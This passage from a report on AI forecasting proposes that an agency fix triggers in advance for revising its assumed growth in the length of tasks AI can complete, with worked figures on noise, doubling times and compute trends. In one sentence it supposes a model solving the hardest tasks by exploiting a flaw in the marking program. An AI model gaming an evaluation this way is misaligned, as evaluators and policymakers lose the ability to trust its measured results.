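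If yearly noise is three quarters of the old trend's growth, the two growth triggers are one standard deviation above and below the forecast for six months. Two results in a row beyond the same trigger would then occur by chance about 5% of the time, counting both directions. This calculation leaves out measurement error, which can be large, so the agency would need many long tasks to keep such errors from setting off its triggers.

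### Why the triggers should come first

People who set triggers only after seeing the data can always find a reason to act or to wait. For example, they may adopt a much faster rate after a single result from a striking new model. Under the sample assumption, they would have to wait for a second result unless the separate condition for an early review was met.

Triggers also make it harder to delay revising an assumption. Britain's OBR delayed in this way when productivity growth was weak. If the agency has agreed in advance what would count as a slower pace, anyone who wants to keep the old assumption after two weak results has to explain why.

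The agency can also decide beforehand how far to move the rate. Suppose task lengths grow sixfold in each of the first two half-years, doubling every 71 days. Under the shrinkage rule, one year of new data gets half the weight, so the agency would shorten its assumed doubling time from 124 days to 90. If lengths grew by only 1.2 times in each half-year, it would lengthen the doubling time to 211 days. In both cases the agency responds to the new data without assuming that the pace of one unusual year will last.

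Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, but they advise against tying a fixed response to them. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The importance of a result depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. It makes sense for the agency to fix the rule for updating the growth rate in advance but decide at the review what to buy. For example, if a model solved the hardest tasks by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, the agency would need to repair the tests, not make them longer.

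Trends in computing power and investment may provide warning before test results change. Sarma and colleagues consider these trends more robust signals than predictions of specific dates. A fall in spending would not slow AI immediately, because developers would still have the chips they had already bought, so the agency would have time to reconsider the later years of its plan before paying for tests it might not need.
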